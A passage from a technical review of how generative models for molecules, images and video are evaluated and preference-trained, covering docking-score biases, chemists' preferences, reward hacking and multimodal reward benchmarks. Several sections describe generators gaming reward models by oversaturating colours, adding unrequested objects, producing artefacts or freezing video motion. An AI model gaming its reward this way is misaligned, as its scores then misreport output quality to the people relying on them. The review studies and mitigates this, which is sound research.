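One weakness of docking programs is that they add up contacts between the molecule and the protein, so extra atoms usually improve the score even if they contribute little. Suppose molecule A has 40 heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) and a docking energy of −10 kcal/mol, while molecule B has 20 heavy atoms and −8 kcal/mol. A ranks first by total energy, but B ranks first by binding strength per heavy atom, with $8/20=0.40$ kcal/mol compared with $10/40=0.25$ for A.

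In *CBGBench*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of −0.67 between a molecule's Vina energy and its number of atoms, so size alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in energy. Their benchmark reports binding strength both in total and per atom. It compares 12 generators, so the ranks in the table are out of 12.

| Generator | Energy after docking | Rank | Binding strength per atom | Rank |
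|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolCRAFT | −7.79 | 1 | 0.364 | 5 |
| LiGAN | −7.70 | 2 | 0.390 | 3 |
| TargetDiff | −7.41 | 4 | 0.354 | 7 |
| Pocket2Mol | −7.05 | 7 | 0.412 | 1 |
| D3FG | −6.78 | 8 | 0.401 | 2 |

DecompDPO's average docking energy improved by 8%, but its molecules also grew by 7%, from 29.4 to 31.6 atoms. Dividing the averages gives 0.302 kcal/mol per atom before training and 0.304 after, so nearly all of the gain in binding could come from size. When Cheng and colleagues trained DecompDPO on docking energy alone, its molecules averaged −10.50 kcal/mol and 31.7 atoms, or 0.331 kcal/mol per atom, so the method can improve binding beyond the effect of size. AliDiff's molecules hardly grew, and the same rough calculation gives an increase from 0.356 to 0.365 kcal/mol per atom.

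Dividing by size has the opposite bias, toward small molecules. A fragment with eight atoms and an energy of −4 scores 0.50 per atom, better than A or B, but by Vina's estimate it would bind hundreds of times more weakly than B. Chemists may still want such a fragment early in a project, because they can build on it, but later they need strong total binding. A fair test should report both total and per-atom energy, or compare molecules of similar size.

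A docking score for one protein also doesn't show whether a molecule binds to others, reaches the right organ, or breaks down too quickly. Docking programs usually hold the protein still, although its shape can change when a molecule binds. The developers of DrugFlow estimated the shape of empty pockets by computer and found that atoms in the protein's side chains were typically about 2 ångströms from their positions in the occupied pocket, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

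Researchers have known about these limits for years. *We Should at Least Be Able to Design Molecules That Dock Well* (2020) proposed docking as a more realistic test than the simple formulas then in use, but called it only a simple proxy for actual binding. Generators of the time struggled even with this proxy, and their best molecules generally docked no better than the top 10% of ZINC, a public library of compounds.

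### Impossible shapes and positions

A molecule with a good docking score may have a shape it could not hold, or may overlap the protein. Strain energy is how much more energy a molecule has in its generated shape than in a relaxed one. A clash occurs when an atom of the molecule is too close to an atom of the protein. Cheng and colleagues measured both, along with the share of molecules that passed PoseBusters, a set of checks on geometry and overlap.

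| Molecules | Median strain energy | Average clashes | Passed PoseBusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ligands | 107 | 5.5 | 95.0% |
| Pocket2Mol | 189 | 6.2 | 73.1% |
| DecompDiff | 354 | 15.4 | 54.6% |
| DecompDPO | 323 | 15.1 | 56.6% |

DecompDPO did slightly better than DecompDiff on all three measures, but over 40% of its molecules still failed the checks. Its molecules had nearly three times as many clashes as the known ligands and about twice as many per atom, so their larger size explains only part of the difference.

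Part of the improvement came from a penalty that Cheng and colleagues added to the reward. It applies when a bond length or angle is more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data. When software relaxed the molecules' shapes, they released a median of 672 kcal/mol with the penalty and 887 without it. The penalty covers only the molecule's own geometry, so it doesn't directly prevent clashes with the protein. Cheng and colleagues point out that Gu and colleagues did not check whether AliDiff's molecules had plausible shapes.

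Only 74% of DecompDPO's outputs were connected, chemically valid molecules, compared with 98% of Pocket2Mol's. Multiplying that 74% by the 43.9% success rate gives about 33 successful molecules per 100 attempts, up from about 20 before preference training. The improvement is clear, but the result is less impressive than the success rate alone. DrugFlow's preference training also improved the chosen properties while moderately reducing the share of valid molecules.

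Clashes are common in other generators too. Lin and colleagues counted a molecule as clashing if any of its atoms overlapped a protein atom by at least 0.4 ångströms. The share of clashing molecules ranged from 7% for LiGAN to almost 100% for GraphBP. Re-docking can remove many clashes by moving the molecule, so readers may miss them if a paper reports only re-docked energies.

### Synthesis, toxicity and diversity

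The usual estimate of how hard a molecule is to make depends on how complex it is and how common its fragments are. It runs from 1 for easy to 10 for hard, and papers on drug design often convert it to a scale where 1 is easiest:

$$\text{ease of synthesis}=\frac{10-\mathrm{SA}}{9}$$

AliDiff's average of 0.57 corresponds to a raw synthetic accessibility (SA) score of about 4.9, and the known ligands' 0.73 to 3.4. Blaschke, Kienzle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Drug Discovery*, treat molecules with scores above 4.5 as unlikely to be synthesisable. By that standard, AliDiff's average molecule would be a poor candidate however well it docked. But the score doesn't include a plan for making the molecule, and Lin and colleagues warn that researchers often ignore its shortcomings. A chemist may know a short route to a molecule whose score suggests it is hard to make.

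Toxicity filters, which flag unstable or reactive groups that have caused problems before, are also approximate. *Molexar* (2026), a paper on a generator of the same name, reports results on MolGenBench, a benchmark with 120 proteins that tests both designing molecules from scratch and improving existing ones. About 85% of Molexar's molecules passed the benchmark's filters, compared with about 70% of molecules with known activity.

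This doesn't mean that Molexar's molecules are better than the known ones. An active molecule may bind well and still be too reactive for a drug, so rejecting it would be correct. But a filter that rejects 30% of active molecules may also remove some useful ones. A molecule that passes lacks certain warning signs but may still be toxic for other reasons. MolGenBench also checks whether generators can rediscover known drug molecules. This is closer to evidence of usefulness, though a generator that fails to find a known drug may still design a good new one.

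Diversity matters because similar molecules tend to fail together. If 100 candidates share a core that damages the liver, a chemist has few alternatives. AliDiff's diversity score fell only from 0.74 to 0.73, but it dropped more when Gu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to let the generator move further from the original. *MolRGen* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules for about 4,500 proteins, reports that reinforcement learning consistently reduced chemical diversity. Its trained model did worse than specialised chemical generators under strict diversity requirements.

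### When the benchmark changes

Molecular generators have their own benchmarks because test suites that span several media leave them out. Scores from two of these benchmarks may not be comparable, even when both use the same docking program. Lin and colleagues retrained the 12 generators they tested in one code base, with similar neural networks where possible. DecompDiff's average energy after docking was −7.10 in their test, but Gu and colleagues list it as −8.39. LiGAN's average was lower in Lin and colleagues' test (−7.70) than in Gu and colleagues' table (−6.33).

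Differences of 1.3 or 1.4 kcal/mol are about four times AliDiff's gain after re-docking. Gu and colleagues measured that gain by comparing AliDiff with the generator it came from under the same conditions, so these differences don't disprove it. But with differences this large, comparing an aligned generator from one paper with an ordinary one from another is unreliable. None of the 12 generators in Lin and colleagues' test had preference training, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much such training helps.

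The right way to judge a generator also depends on its training goal. DrugFlow's developers argue that a model trained only to imitate known molecules should produce a similar mix of sizes, shapes and properties, and shouldn't be expected to beat its training data on docking scores. They judge their base model by statistical distances between generated and training molecules, much as FID compares collections of images. Preference training deliberately moves the model away from the training data, so they report the properties themselves for the aligned versions.

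The Nanotechnology Molecular Optimization benchmark, which Blaschke and colleagues introduced in 2026, leaves drug design altogether. Two of its three tasks ask for a molecule that bridges two gold contacts. One such molecule should block heat, and the other should turn heat into electricity efficiently. The third task asks for molecules on a gold surface that help detect terahertz radiation. A program builds the structure and uses approximate quantum simulation to compute the relevant property, $O$. The overall fitness of a molecule $x$ is

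$$f(x)=c\cdot O(x)\cdot P_{\mathrm{SA}}(x)\cdot P_{\mathrm{rot}}(x)\cdot\Theta(x)$$

where $c$ is a constant that puts the tasks on a similar scale. $P_{\mathrm{SA}}$ lowers the score of molecules that are hard to make, and $P_{\mathrm{rot}}$ that of floppy ones. With two rotatable bonds, a molecule keeps 82% of its score, but with six it keeps only 8%. $\Theta$ is 0 if the molecule can't form a valid junction or fails the stability and chemical filters, and 1 otherwise. Each method may evaluate 10,000 molecules per task.

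On these tasks, advanced optimisation methods did worse than simple genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best molecules found so far. Blaschke and colleagues say this is mainly because existing methods have no natural way to represent where a molecule attaches to the gold, and because many were trained on collections of drug-like molecules. Some also did well on older benchmarks partly because their settings were tuned separately for each task.

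The result shows that high scores on drug-like tasks may not carry over to other kinds of chemistry. It doesn't show which method is best for designing drugs, since a bias toward drug-like molecules may be useful there. Blaschke and colleagues' own method uses a representation that includes the attachment points and learns from artificial molecules instead of drug collections. On all three tasks, it found molecules that did better in simulation than the best in the literature, but nobody has shown that they perform as well in a real device.

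### What chemists choose

Computed scores leave out much of what experienced chemists consider. *The Chemical Imitation Game* gives as examples whether a molecule is affordable to make, how the body will break it down, whether its mechanism is plausible, and whether a company could patent it. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, 35 Novartis chemists could draw on such judgement. Their task was to compare molecules as if in an early search for drug candidates and quickly pick the one they would rather pursue.

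Two preliminary rounds tested whether the chemists' choices were consistent. Agreement between chemists, corrected for chance, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If chance agreement is 50%, two chemists agreed on about 70% and 66% of pairs, similar to the 65% for trained annotators of images in ImageReward. When a pair came up again, individual chemists repeated their earlier choice 79% to 100% of the time. The chemists therefore had fairly stable preferences that differed between individuals.

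*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, an older study, fitted a separate model to each chemist's selections, and its results suggest how preferences can differ. Size mattered most to one chemist, who preferred larger fragments, while polarity mattered most to another. A single score trained on both chemists' choices would be a compromise between their preferences.

The Novartis team still found a shared pattern in the chemists' choices. AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two possible answers, rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when data collection ended. The learned score also separated approved drugs from molecules a program had assembled systematically, which QED barely did. But the drugs were larger on average, and when the team left out the larger ones, QED separated the groups too.

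The team then used the score to steer a generator, which produced 500 molecules with the best scores it could find and 500 with the worst. The best looked like ordinary drug molecules, while the worst had long flexible chains and reactive groups. This was a visual check of examples, so it doesn't show that chemists would prefer the new molecules in a blind comparison. The researchers also found it useful to guard against reward hacking by limiting or stopping the optimisation before scores became too extreme.

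These pairs can also test other evaluators. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* uses 1,000 of them to check whether language models' choices match chemists' preferences. Since the chemists often disagreed with each other, a model that differs from them on some pairs isn't necessarily wrong.

### One chemist and 100,000 molecules

CheapVS uses a chemist's choices to guide a search through an existing library, without a generator. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, tested it on EGFR, a protein targeted by cancer drugs, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor. They hid 37 known drugs and late-stage candidates for EGFR, and 58 for DRD2, in a library of 100,000 molecules.

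The program starts with a random 1% of the library. In each round, the chemist compares 200 pairs of molecules, seeing their structures and computed properties such as docking energy, molecular weight and predicted half-life. A model learns which combinations the chemist prefers and selects the next 0.5% of the library to examine. In one full experiment, a single chemist compared 2,200 pairs in about 10 hours, or roughly 16 seconds per pair. The model predicted held-out choices with 80.4% accuracy.

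After examining 6% of the library, CheapVS had found 16 of the 37 EGFR drugs. A search by docking energy alone found about eight (22%), and random selection would find about two. For DRD2, CheapVS found 37 of the 58 drugs. When it had found more than 60% of them, a search by energy alone had found none.

These are large gains, but the experiment doesn't isolate the chemist's contribution. CheapVS used several properties, while the comparison method used only docking energy. A fixed formula combining the same properties might have done nearly as well. The team also chose different properties for each protein and confirmed that these properties distinguished known drugs from other molecules, which made the hidden drugs easier to find. The results come from only two runs for EGFR and one for DRD2.

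A fixed formula would probably need to be more than a weighted sum, though. A linear model correctly predicted 61% of the chemist's choices when it treated each property separately, and 74% when it included combinations of up to four properties. So the weight the chemist gave to docking energy seems to have depended on the other properties. Methods that add up several scores, such as DecompDPO, can't represent this.

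The choice of docking method mattered too, because modelling a chemist's preferences can't make up for poor estimates of the properties the chemist sees. CheapVS found 43% of the EGFR drugs with Vina but only about 10% with Chai-1, a neural network that predicts how molecules fit proteins and takes much more computation.

### Software, chemists and laboratory tests

Software is best for checking properties that follow directly from a molecule's structure, such as whether its bonds are possible, whether it overlaps the protein in a given position, and whether it duplicates another candidate. Docking can also narrow a long list of candidates, but a laboratory shouldn't choose which of two molecules to make based on a small difference in their docking energies.

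Chemists' judgments are more useful when several molecules pass these checks and the decision depends on cost, synthesis or the needs of a project. More than one chemist should judge the same pairs, because chemists have different priorities. However, their choices are weak evidence of binding strength.

Teams should use a laboratory assay, which measures a molecule's effect on a protein or on cells, to determine whether the molecule binds and shows signs of toxicity. An assay can't guarantee that a drug will work in patients. Assays are also expensive, so most molecules are never tested. Teams should therefore occasionally test some molecules that their filters rejected, since otherwise they can't learn how many good ones they are losing.

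None of the papers on AliDiff, DecompDPO or DrugFlow reports a laboratory assay of the generated molecules. Gu and colleagues leave use in real drug projects to future work. Lin and colleagues tried several ordinary generators on two real drug targets, but compared the results with known active molecules only by computer. CheapVS found drugs with known effects, but other researchers had already designed and tested them. Drug companies may have tested aligned generators privately, but the published evidence on AliDiff, DecompDPO and DrugFlow doesn't show that preference training leads to more molecules that work.

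A direct test would take random samples from the same generator before and after preference training, make the molecules, and measure them without telling the laboratory which version produced each one. If 5% of the old version's molecules were active and 10% of the new version's were, the test would need about 430 molecules from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A larger improvement, to 25%, would need only about 50 from each. Molecules that the chemists can't make should count as failures, because leaving them out would hide a generator's tendency to produce molecules that score well but can't be synthesised.

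## What happens when generators are trained against a score

An evaluator can agree with people on ordinary outputs and still fail once a generator learns to maximise its score. Suppose an image reward model has one fault, which is that it gives oversaturated pictures one point too many. If only one in 1,000 of the original generator's pictures is oversaturated, the fault barely affects the reward model's accuracy on a test set. But training with $\beta=0.1$ makes these pictures about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. If all the pictures would otherwise score the same, the share of oversaturated ones after training is

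$$\frac{0.001\times e^{10}}{0.001\times e^{10}+0.999}\approx 96\%$$

With $\beta=1$, the share would be only 0.3%, so the damage depends on both the fault and how hard the developer optimises. Training can also lead the generator to make kinds of pictures that the reward model was not trained on, and the reward model's accuracy on old pictures is weak evidence of its accuracy on these. Docking scores can fail in the same way, because adding atoms to a molecule usually improves its score.

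*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse. Only human judgement can confirm reward hacking under that definition, but most studies of it use automatic scores.

### When the training score is also the test

In the oversaturation example, the average score rises by almost a full point, so the training would look successful in a circular test, which reuses the same reward model.

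Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, use the same five scores to train an image generator and to produce their main results. They generate eight images per prompt, rank them with PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetics program, and make a preference pair from the images with the best and worst average ranks. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beats the original in 78.5% of score comparisons. A standard DPO method trained on the same kind of ranking wins 74.8%. The new method is therefore better at raising these scores, but the results don't show that people prefer its images.

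Averaging the five win rates can also hide a loss on one score. When the team trained the larger generator SDXL and tested it on another prompt set, the average win rate was 77.0%, but the win rate by CLIP, the score that most directly measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 45.8%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a less circular test in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. They trained on human choices from Pick-a-Pic and evaluated with the same five scores, though one of these, PickScore, was itself trained on choices from the same website. They also asked people to compare images for 100 prompts and say which they preferred, which looked better and which matched the prompt better. Their method beat the alternatives on all three questions, which is stronger evidence than the scores.

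A third paper, *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), trains generators on either an aesthetics score or HPS v2. It then uses HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore to check how well the outputs match their prompts, so when HPS v2 is the training reward, one of the three checks is circular. All three papers have some overlap between training and testing, though three papers are too few to show how common the practice is.

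Testing a generator with a different evaluator from the one used in training may not be enough. PickScore and HPS v2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetics program uses CLIP's features. Four of the five scores in Hu and colleagues' test therefore depend on CLIP and may share its weaknesses.

### Four ways to train the same generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four rewards and tracked eight scores during training. The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

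Training mostly improved the scores closest to the reward. HPS training raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for objects and prompt match, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or ORM raised object and prompt-match scores but lowered HPS and aesthetic scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used as rewards, did not improve steadily under any of the training rewards.

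Each reward also gave the images a recognisable style. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and unnaturally strong colours. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which made the objects easy to recognise but the images less varied and realistic. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong.

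Training against each of the four rewards produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, one sound and one with visible artefacts, and tested which image each evaluator scored higher. The table shows results for most of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy, ties as half |
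|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics program | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS is close to guessing, and the aesthetics program scores the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. Grounding DINO and ORM give both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, though they are right on about three quarters of the rest. A racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket, so the generator is not penalized for drawing one.

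ArtifactReward, the team's remedy, scores an image by the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. A program improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. The final version lists faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. If the labelled images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy is an overestimate.

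The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores, from 0 to 1, for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
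| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. It usually lowered the aesthetic grade, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller model trained with HPS. The team attributes this to less exaggerated colours.

The results for the original rewards are less clear. On the smaller model, every reward improved realism over no training, despite the artefacts. On the larger one, HPS and Grounding DINO reduced realism. The realism grades also come from GPT-4o, which did poorly as a judge in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The pictures and the 202 pairs are good evidence that the rewards miss artefacts, but the grades don't show how much people would like the repaired generator.

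### Replacing one score with written rules

With a single score, an attractive image can make up for a missing detail. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) gives an example from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against HPSv3. The prompt described a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

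Their alternative scores each image against 20 written rules. A language model looks at 256 pairs that people have judged, explains why the winner is better, and turns its explanations into general rules. A vision-language model then estimates how likely it is that an image satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r=\sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\,P(\text{"Yes"}\mid\text{image, prompt, rule }j)$$

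Logistic regression weights the rules to best predict people's choices and removes those that add little. The program then looks for pairs that the rules still rank wrongly and writes new rules to explain them, for ten rounds in total. Finding the rules takes two to four hours on four graphics processors, but scoring an image takes 20 model calls instead of one.

Kao and colleagues trained the generator with each reward and tested it on two prompt-following benchmarks, TIIF and UniGenBench++. The rules in the table come from pairs in HPSv3's dataset.

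| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Written rules | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training against HPSv3 improved both TIIF scores for prompt-following. Much of the gain on short prompts came from written text in images, where the score rose from 45.7 to 62.0. Testing on UniGenBench++ revealed losses that were not visible in the TIIF scores. The overall score fell, and the largest drops on short prompts were in grammar (62.3 to 53.2) and style (87.6 to 81.2).

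Training against the written rules gave better results on both benchmarks than training against HPSv3, although HPSv3 was more accurate at predicting choices in its own test set.

Thirty annotators also compared four images for each of 20 prompts, one from the original generator and one each from versions trained with an ordinary reward model, an older set of rules and AutoRubric-T2I. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I version's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error of about four points treats all 600 choices as independent, but they cover only 20 prompts, so the result is less certain for new prompts. The 44.8% also doesn't show whether annotators preferred the original generator to the version trained with an ordinary reward model, the comparison that would reveal reward hacking.

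### Combining rewards without adding new loopholes

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues published the largest test so far of combined rewards, using the reward model they had trained on Arena votes. They first trained the generator FLUX.2-dev with that model as the only reward. The reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. An AI judge rated the trained generator below the original at including requested content, and the gap widened as training continued.

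The team then added three kinds of checks, all carried out by a vision-language model:

- Questions about requested content, on average 18 per prompt, check the objects, attributes and relations that the prompt mentions.
- Questions about unwanted content check for additions, but only when the prompt is strict. Without this restriction, the generator removed harmless background details and left a flat white field.
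- Two detectors look for known forms of reward hacking. One finds garbled text, and the other compares the image with one from the original generator to see whether a requested drawing or cartoon has become more like a photograph.

The detectors act as vetoes. If $z$ is an image's preference reward relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the adjusted reward is

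$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

Under the veto, an attractive image with garbled text falls from $z=1.5$ to 0, while an unattractive one with $z=-0.5$ stays at −0.5. Passing the detector adds nothing to an image's score, so the generator can't raise its reward that way alone. When the team gave points for passing instead, the win rate against the original generator was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

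The next table gives win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev in per cent, according to two AI judges.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Older mixture, including PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Requested content only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Arena reward model only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Arena reward model and requested content | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus unwanted content | 64.2 | 56.1 |
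| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Combining rewards is not enough, since the older mixture did worst in Gemini's evaluation. The Arena reward model and the content questions work well together because each penalises faults that don't lower the other's score. But they left a loophole. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toy easier to recognise. The questions about unwanted content discourage such additions.

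Gemini's figures are probably too high. For each reward, the team saved five versions of the generator during training and reported the one Gemini rated best on the same 1,000 prompts. The combined rewards also help when GPT-5.4 is the judge, but the gains are smaller.

Visitors to Arena then compared the final generator with others. Its rating was 1202, up from 1133 for the original. The 69-point gain implies that people would prefer the new version about 60% of the time, or between 57% and 62% given the published margins of error. For a second generator, Ideogram-4, training without the vetoes raised the rating by about 20 points, which implies a 53% win rate.

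These votes are the best evidence here that training against a score can produce images people prefer. They are new judgements of new images, but they come from the same website as the reward model's training data, so the gain might be smaller with other voters. The votes don't show that the vetoes helped, because FLUX.2-dev had already reached 1190 without them and the 12 points added with them are within the margin of error. People didn't vote on a version trained only on the Arena reward model, so the evidence that this version did worse comes from AI judges.

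The detectors also cover only faults that someone has already noticed. Ban and colleagues chose the two detectors by examining 205 images on which their earlier version had failed. Longer training or another generator might produce a new fault, which someone would have to find before a detector could cover it.

### Loss of diversity

Training can reduce variety even when the reward model is right. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of spaniels and terriers, and people slightly prefer the spaniels, by 0.2 points. With $\beta=0.1$, spaniels become $e^{2}=7.4$ times as likely as terriers and make up 88% of the pictures. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exact solution approaches producing only the highest-scoring image.

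*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator doesn't fully prevent a loss of variety. Training estimates the penalty from images that the current generator produces. Once the generator stops drawing terriers, for example, no samples remain to show that they are missing.

In the team's examples, generators trained against PickScore repeated similar subjects and compositions. The team also mapped the images using DreamSim, which estimates how different two images look. The area the images covered on the map shrank steadily during training.

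DRIFT is a training method that adds noise to the prompt, leaves out images with unusual scores, and rewards images for differing from others made from the same prompt. At the same level of alignment, it kept between 4% and 81% more diversity than other methods. Alignment has to be matched in this comparison because a method that hardly changes the generator will also preserve its diversity.

A diversity score needs a quality score beside it, since a generator that returns random noise would score as very diverse. In Ban and colleagues' evaluation, judges saw only one image from each generator per prompt, so the win rates can't show whether training made the images more alike.

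### Videos that stop moving

In video, a generator can raise its score by reducing movement. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained the video generator Wan2.1 against a reward model that scores compressed, partly denoised video. This saves the cost of producing full frames, but it also means that nobody sees what the reward model is scoring. Without any training on real videos to hold it in place, the generator's output began to blur at around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. With such training, the decline was slower:

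| Training step | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Subject consistency | Spread of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.74 |

The last column compares the variety of generated and real videos, as measured with the reward model, and 1 means equally varied. By step 500, the generated videos were less varied than real ones but had higher average scores (0.753 against 0.554). Subject consistency improved, probably because the subjects moved less. The reward and consistency scores alone would therefore have shown steady progress.

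The size of the decline is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper lists a motion score of 67.1 and an image quality of 60.0 for fixed-reward training at step 500, so the same setup may fail differently from run to run.

The team's solution, CoRe, keeps updating the reward model as the generator trains. Before each change to the generator, the reward model takes ten training steps on the generator's latest videos and on good and poor real ones. After 600 steps, the average of six VBench scores was 84.1, up from 81.4 for the original generator. The average would have fallen without the motion score, which rose from 68.1 to 86.7. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4 and subject consistency from 96.4 to 92.9. These scores are all automatic, so they don't show whether people would prefer the livelier but less consistent videos.

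### How to test a generator during training

A developer should save the generator at several stages of training and test every saved version on the same set of prompts, not used in training. The invented results below show what a single test at the end would miss.

| Stage | Training reward | Win rate, separate evaluator | Win rate, people | Average distance between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
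| Original | 3.0 | – | – | 0.75 |
| Early | 3.6 | 58% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Middle | 4.2 | 63% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Late | 4.9 | 61% | 46% | 0.42 |

The win rates are against the original. The training reward favours the late version, which people like less than the original. The separate evaluator shows only a slight sign of the problem, perhaps because it misses some of the same faults as the reward model. To reduce that risk, the developer should choose evaluators with a different underlying model and different training data, and add checks for specific faults such as malformed objects, missing content and lack of motion.

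People don't need to judge every saved version on every prompt. About 200 comparisons, each with a different prompt and no ties, give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate over the original. Detecting a 55% win rate takes almost 800. To choose between the early and middle versions, the developer should show people the two side by side, which takes about 2,000 comparisons in total. Comparing their separate win rates would take about 4,200 for each version. The raters should resemble the people who will use the generator. The final comparison should use new prompts, because choosing the best of several versions inflates its result on the prompts used to choose it.

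To measure diversity, the developer needs several outputs per prompt from each version. In the example, the middle version's win rate is three points higher than the early version's, but the distance between its images is 17% smaller. That trade may suit someone who wants one polished picture but not a designer who wants twenty ideas.

Comparisons of training methods should also match how far each method has raised its reward, because the same number of steps can raise it by very different amounts. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains every method until its aesthetics score is close to 6.0, then compares the other scores. It also tracks those scores as training continues. For its own method, they hold up well until the aesthetics score reaches about 7, then decline slightly. Stopping before that point would avoid the decline but leave the fault in the reward model for later training runs.

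## Test suites that span several modalities

Most of the tests in the previous sections cover one kind of output, and each team chose its own prompts, raters and rules for ties. In their survey of diffusion alignment, Liu and colleagues argue that progress beyond still images depends on overcoming a severe shortage of preference data. They expect the solution to involve standardised benchmarks across domains and more universal reward models. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to test even image generators.

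### How Omni-RewardBench works

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Omni-RewardBench, the broadest test of evaluators so far. It has 3,725 human-labelled items in nine tasks. Four tasks compare written answers to text-only questions or to questions about an image, a video or a sound recording. The other five, which make up 1,980 of the items, compare generated images, edited images, videos, audio clips and 3D objects. Chan and colleagues presented a different benchmark with the same name at the ACL conference in 2026, so a score on "Omni-RewardBench" is ambiguous unless the paper is cited.

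Each item includes a criterion that an annotator wrote in ordinary English. For a pair of generated swords, one criterion is whether the parts connect in a way that would let the sword work as a real weapon. The evaluator receives the prompt, both outputs and the criterion, and must pick the output that people chose on that criterion. A sword may win on structure but lose on another criterion, such as whether it has the chain that the prompt requested.

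Written criteria make it possible to test whether a judge model can set aside its own preferences. Jin and colleagues first had two models choose without seeing the criterion. They then showed the models the criterion and compared accuracy on items where the first choice had matched the human label with accuracy on items where it hadn't. GPT-4o-mini was 26.3 points less accurate on the second group, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 18.5 points less accurate. A judge that followed the criterion perfectly would show no drop, but some drop is expected from any other judge because the first group contains only items it had already got right.

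The number of items overstates how many outputs the benchmark covers. An image pair has 7.6 criteria on average, and a pair of 3D objects has 4.2. If each item is one pair with one criterion, as the paper's definitions suggest, the 509 image items come from about 67 pairs of images and the 302 3D items from about 72 pairs of objects. An evaluator that misreads one image may get several items wrong, so the results are less precise than they would be if the items were independent.

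Three computer science doctoral students who co-wrote the paper labelled the data. They discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they disagreed about the winner. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, which is high for preference data, but three people from one field can't represent the range of tastes that the earlier image datasets tried to capture.

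The 3D objects all come from one generator, MVDream, and from the dataset that Ye and colleagues collected for DreamReward. An evaluator receives each object as a picture that combines several rendered views. It can't turn the object or inspect its polygons, so the task tests how well it judges pictures of 3D objects.

### Why accuracy differs between tasks

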